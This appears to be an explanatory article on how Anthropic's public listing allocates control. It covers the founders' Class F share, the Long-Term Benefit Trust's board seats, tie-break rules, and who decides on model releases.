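| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's biggest partners, Google and Amazon, each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but they hold Class N shares, which don't let them vote on most matters. If they sell the shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A.

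Anthropic is also using Class N for a charitable fund. Shortly before the listing, it presented a plan to put 5% of its stock into the fund, which could donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). That stake is worth about $55 billion at the offering price. A fund that size could have been an important voter, but its shares will carry no general votes.

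thezvi reports that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock that employee has pledged to charity.

### Seven founders and one share

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei is the chief executive. His sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

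The share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have *A* votes between them, the Class F share has

(0.501 / 0.499) × *A*,

or slightly more than all of them together. With 10 billion Class A votes, it would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the weight of the Class F share rises to match.

In practice the founders have more than 50.1% of the votes. Many small investors don't vote, and if holders of only 80% of the Class A stock did, the Class F share would account for almost 56% of the votes cast. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which numbered about 1.7 billion at the end of September, including some stock options, or around 13% of the company.

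Anthropic's founders could sell every Class A share they own and still control the general vote, whereas Zuckerberg would lose votes at Meta if he sold enough stock. But no single founder controls that vote, and the arrangement can end while some of them are still at the company.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, about 18 months after the fifth founder leaves. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

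Investors still could not replace those three directors all at once. Anthropic plans a staggered board for the period after most of the founders have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the three seats came up one at a time, investors would need three annual meetings to win them all, and the Trust would still have its four seats.

thezvi expects the founders' control to last until well after the point at which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders will control the general vote through the years when Anthropic faces its most dangerous release decisions, and the rules for a company without them will matter only later.

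Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the company says it qualifies because the Trust can elect a majority of the board. Controlled companies usually have a dominant owner, but the Trust has no financial stake.

### When public investors want a director out

Suppose that pension funds and other public investors decide that one of Anthropic's directors is doing a bad job.

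If the Trust elected that director, they have no vote on the matter. They can write to the trustees, who may dismiss the director or ignore the letter.

If shareholders elected the director, the investors can vote, but they will lose unless they persuade, in effect, four founders to join them. Even if every Class A share, including the founders' own, were voted against the director, that would be 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that they can't change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote."

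Ordinary shareholders might gain influence if the founders are divided. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote, but if one left and the others split three against three, the Class F votes would generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough shares took part. A director opposed by 60% of Class A votes would then lose. This is the only situation before the founders leave in which ordinary shareholders clearly decide an election.

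The same arithmetic applies to shareholder proposals. A proposal for a report on model safety would fail whenever the founders opposed it, but outsiders could work out how other shareholders had voted. If everyone voted and the official result was 30% in favor, about 60% of the Class A votes would have been for it.

### When the founders and the Trust disagree

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model. Dario Amodei wants to release it next week, but the trustees think it needs three more months of testing.

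The trustees can't postpone the release or dismiss Amodei as chief executive themselves, but their four directors are a majority of the board and can do either if they vote together. The trustees can tell those directors what they think, and if the directors side with Amodei, the trustees can remove them and elect others. The founders can't protect a director whom the Trust wants to remove, because the Class F share has no vote on those seats.

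The founders also have no obvious way to get around the Trust by enlarging the board, because Class T directors make up a majority of its authorized seats. But thezvi cautions that one of the four seats follows more complicated rules than the others. If those rules gave anyone else a say, the Trust could count on only three directors.

An empty seat can change the result by making a tie possible. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

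| Directors in office | Trust's directors | Other directors | Result if the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| Six, with one of the Trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, so the model goes out |

Between May and October 2026, therefore, the Trust's directors could not have stopped a release that Amodei and the other two directors supported. They would also have struggled to dismiss him. He probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a motion that ties three to three fails anyway.

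Even a full board might hesitate, given that OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Anthropic's founders have worked together since before they started the company, and several run its most important research. If the Trust's four directors overruled them on something they cared about, some might resign and take colleagues with them.

The Trust has one advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which shares nine directors with the company it supervises. None of the trustees named since 2025 sits on Anthropic's board, so they can call a board decision a mistake without admitting to a mistake of their own.

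### When shareholders want to end the Trust

The Trust's power depends on how hard it is to remove. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained board seats, but Anthropic did not disclose the percentages.

Press reports have put the figure at 85%. That number is hard to apply to the listed company, because Class E and Class F did not exist in 2023. Whose votes count matters as much as the percentage.

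If the vote worked like a general shareholder vote, the Class F share would count for 50.1%. To end the Trust at a threshold of *q*, the founders would need this fraction of the Class A votes:

(*q* − 0.501) / 0.499.

If the Class F share did not count, the Trust's opponents would need *q* of the Class A votes. The table compares the two cases, assuming everyone votes.

| Threshold | Class A votes needed if the founders use Class F to support ending the Trust | Class A votes needed if Class F doesn't count |
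|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | 85% |

If Class F counts, outside investors can't end the Trust at any of these thresholds without the founders, since Class A has only 49.9% of the total. If Class F doesn't count and the threshold is 85%, anyone with just over 15% of the Class A votes can block the attempt. The founders own around 13% of the whole company and a larger percentage of its Class A stock, because Google and Amazon hold separate Class N shares. The founders could probably block the attempt alone, or with a few employees.

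thezvi's reading of the registration statement points to a different danger. In that account, the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors would then matter much less than Anthropic's own staff.

OpenAI's employees had no votes in 2023, so they had to threaten to quit to put pressure on the board. Anthropic's employees could instead vote to remove the trustees' power, if their Class E votes and the founders' votes were together enough. The employees who have pledged the most to charity have the most Class E votes, and they may care more than most about the company's mission. But they also have a reason to want a high share price, because a higher price means more money for their charities.

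A second way to end the Trust is through the company's charter. loops found that the pre-listing charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. That charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such power had to be in the separate trust agreement. An ordinary charter amendment would also need approval from the board, where directors elected by the Trust normally have a majority.

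Stokel-Walker describes the whole structure as very difficult to change, because several parties have to agree. That should reassure people who worry about a hostile hedge fund, but it is less reassuring if the founders and their staff are on the same side of a dispute.

If Class T disappeared while Class F remained, the founders would presumably choose all seven directors. Anthropic would then be controlled much like Meta, but by seven founders instead of Zuckerberg alone.

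### What the early critics got right

In 2023 and 2024, critics on AI safety forums argued that the Trust might have no real power. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the investor supermajority needed to change the Trust's powers. If investors could easily gather enough votes, the trustees would know that any serious resistance might cost them their powers. They could not win a dispute with investors, though they could make slightly better appointments and resign publicly if they lost.

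One reply was that the trust's power still matters despite its limits, because investors would have to publicly organize a supermajority against a body whose purpose is to protect humanity. That would be embarrassing, and a few large shareholders could refuse to go along.

One clause lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust agreement. The critics also worried that this clause gave investors more power. It probably exists because someone has to be able to sue if trustees break the rules, and a trust set up for a purpose has no ordinary beneficiaries to do so. The clause does not give the public a right to sue.

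The listing documents ease some of these concerns. The Trust now elects most of the board, whereas in 2024 it had only just appointed its first director. Google and Amazon, the investors that worried people most, hold stock that doesn't vote on general matters. The founders' 50.1% also prevents outside investors from taking over the rest of the board.

Critics were right that the Trust's governing documents were secret. On October 22, four days before Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Bilanz carried a Wall Street Journal report that called the Trust opaque and said its rules were undisclosed. Two weeks earlier, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a second private contract, the voting agreement, which might restrict whom the Trust can appoint. By then, investors had put more than $140 billion into Anthropic, and the public had relied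 on the Trust for three years without being able to read either document.

The critics also expected the threat to come from investors, but if thezvi is right about the employees' votes, it now comes mainly from inside the company.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Anthropic's directors can stop a release if they hear about it in time and a majority wants to. It is much less clear whether managers must ask them first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to leave such decisions to the board.

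Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but neither body had to approve it. The board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and a company can change a policy far more easily than a charter.

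According to loops, before the listing the charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of a few major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene.

Advance notice is valuable, but trustees who learn of a release only a day ahead can do little except complain. A part-time trustee would need longer to read the evidence and call the directors.

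KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. If Frazier is right, the committee has no guaranteed vote on releases, unlike its equivalent at OpenAI. It can still recommend that the full board intervene, and a majority of the board could then delay the release.

Directors elected by the Trust are also freer to consider profit than OpenAI's directors, who must ignore it in safety decisions. A director who approved a risky release because Anthropic needed the revenue could argue that they were balancing competing interests, as a PBC's directors must, and a court would rarely disagree.

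### What the Trust has done so far

The Trust's main recorded acts are its appointments. It has chosen a software founder, the co-founder of a streaming service, the head of a drug company and, if loops is right, Liddell. All of them know how to run a large organization, but none is an AI safety researcher. Narasimhan, the drug company head, comes from an industry in which regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

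The trustees have also changed. By mid-2026, Kingston counted only three: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, knew the most about AI risk of the original trustees, and both had left early on. Kingston's list no longer included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had announced.

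On October 21, Anthropic added Christopher Stubbs to the trust, a Harvard physicist who belonged to one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument about a model's abilities better than most trustees, but his field is far from the study of whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

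Kingston thinks the trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less well, although Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns AI could kill everyone. thezvi similarly describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may not need much safety expertise to choose directors, but having little of it is a weakness because they are also supposed to advise on AI risks and will depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain those risks.

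The Trust's advice is the hardest part of its record to judge. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models because of their capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. A restriction like that would be good evidence of the trustees' influence if they had persuaded reluctant managers to adopt it, but if they had only agreed to the managers' plan, it would show only that they were consulted. There is no public example of the Trust removing a director or forcing a delay that Anthropic's managers opposed.

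### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that directors who answer only to investors would find it hard to put the public first when doing so costs money, and that trustees without a financial stake can weigh the public's interests more fairly. Phasing in the trustees' power gave the company time to see how the experiment worked, and allowing a supermajority to change the arrangement guarded against a serious design mistake.

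Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying in its prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It wants to protect them from market pressure and tells investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. The structure would also make an unwelcome takeover harder. Spreading the votes among seven people is better than giving them all to one.

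Still, Anthropic could have relied on the Trust alone, since a body that elects most of the board already protects the company from impatient investors. The founders' share mainly protects their own influence, and the argument for it depends on their staying committed to safety.

They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is some evidence that they are not simply after money. Each had roughly $20 billion of stock at the offering price, so each would still keep about $4 billion. The pledge lowers their personal gain from a risky release, though their charities would gain more.

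thezvi is less impressed by what the company told investors. In that reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger of its work and its willingness to pay for safety. It won't slow down unless the whole industry does. It also plans to use AI to build better AI and says it would lose to rivals if it failed. Companies write registration statements to sell stock and avoid lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of what the founders believe. But the trustees will be supervising a company that has told its shareholders it must keep up.

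### Could it go the way of OpenAI?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He had a point, because Anthropic's directors have a duty to shareholders, which OpenAI's did not.

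That answer, which TIME published in May 2024, is dated. The Trust was then far from choosing a majority of the board. A full group of four Trust directors can now dismiss the chief executive, and investors can't stop them. The Trust would be much less useful if its directors couldn't do this.

Business partners could also put pressure on the board without voting, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to figures thezvi quotes. Anthropic is somewhat less exposed to such pressure than OpenAI was because it has several suppliers, and each wants to keep a very large customer.

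Anthropic's bills may matter more. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more from the listing. It could afford to hold back one model for a few months, but holding back several for a year would be much harder to afford, and directors would face pressure from all sides over the cost.

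### The trustees, the empty seats and the investors

Frazier called the Trust "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which makes the gamble look worse, but it could also have helped, since the founders knew which candidates understood the mission. Their direct influence should fade, because under Anthropic's rules the trustees elect new trustees, and by mid-2026 at least two, Fontaine and Bernanke, had joined after the first group. But the Trust is still a small group that picks its own successors and answers to almost nobody, which is what Fried and Reiter object to at OpenAI.

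Vacancies are a more serious but simpler problem. The Trust took more than two and a half years to appoint its fourth director. It then had a majority for 38 days and left Kreps's seat empty for at least four and a half months, while Anthropic prepared the largest decision in its history. The empty seat gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, whom the Trust is there to check. Trustees may have been slow because they wanted to choose carefully. A deadline for filling seats, or a rule that the tie-break lapses while a Trust seat is vacant, would fix the problem without changing the balance of power.

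With three trustees, two people can choose most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion, assuming the trustees decide by majority.

The design is partly meant to limit the power of public investors. A shareholder majority that could replace the board could also replace cautious directors, and outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have mostly voted against even modest AI proposals. Investors also knew the terms. Before the listing, Kahn noted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that going public would put more pressure on the structure, yet the shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day.

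The drawback is that shareholders who want Anthropic to be more careful are just as powerless as those who want it to move faster. A pension fund that distrusted the founders' judgment could not elect a director over their objections, and the trustees have no duty to meet with the fund.

Investors' one gain from the listing was a lower threshold for suing over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. The stake they need fell from about $22 billion to $2 million, though such a suit would still be hard to win.
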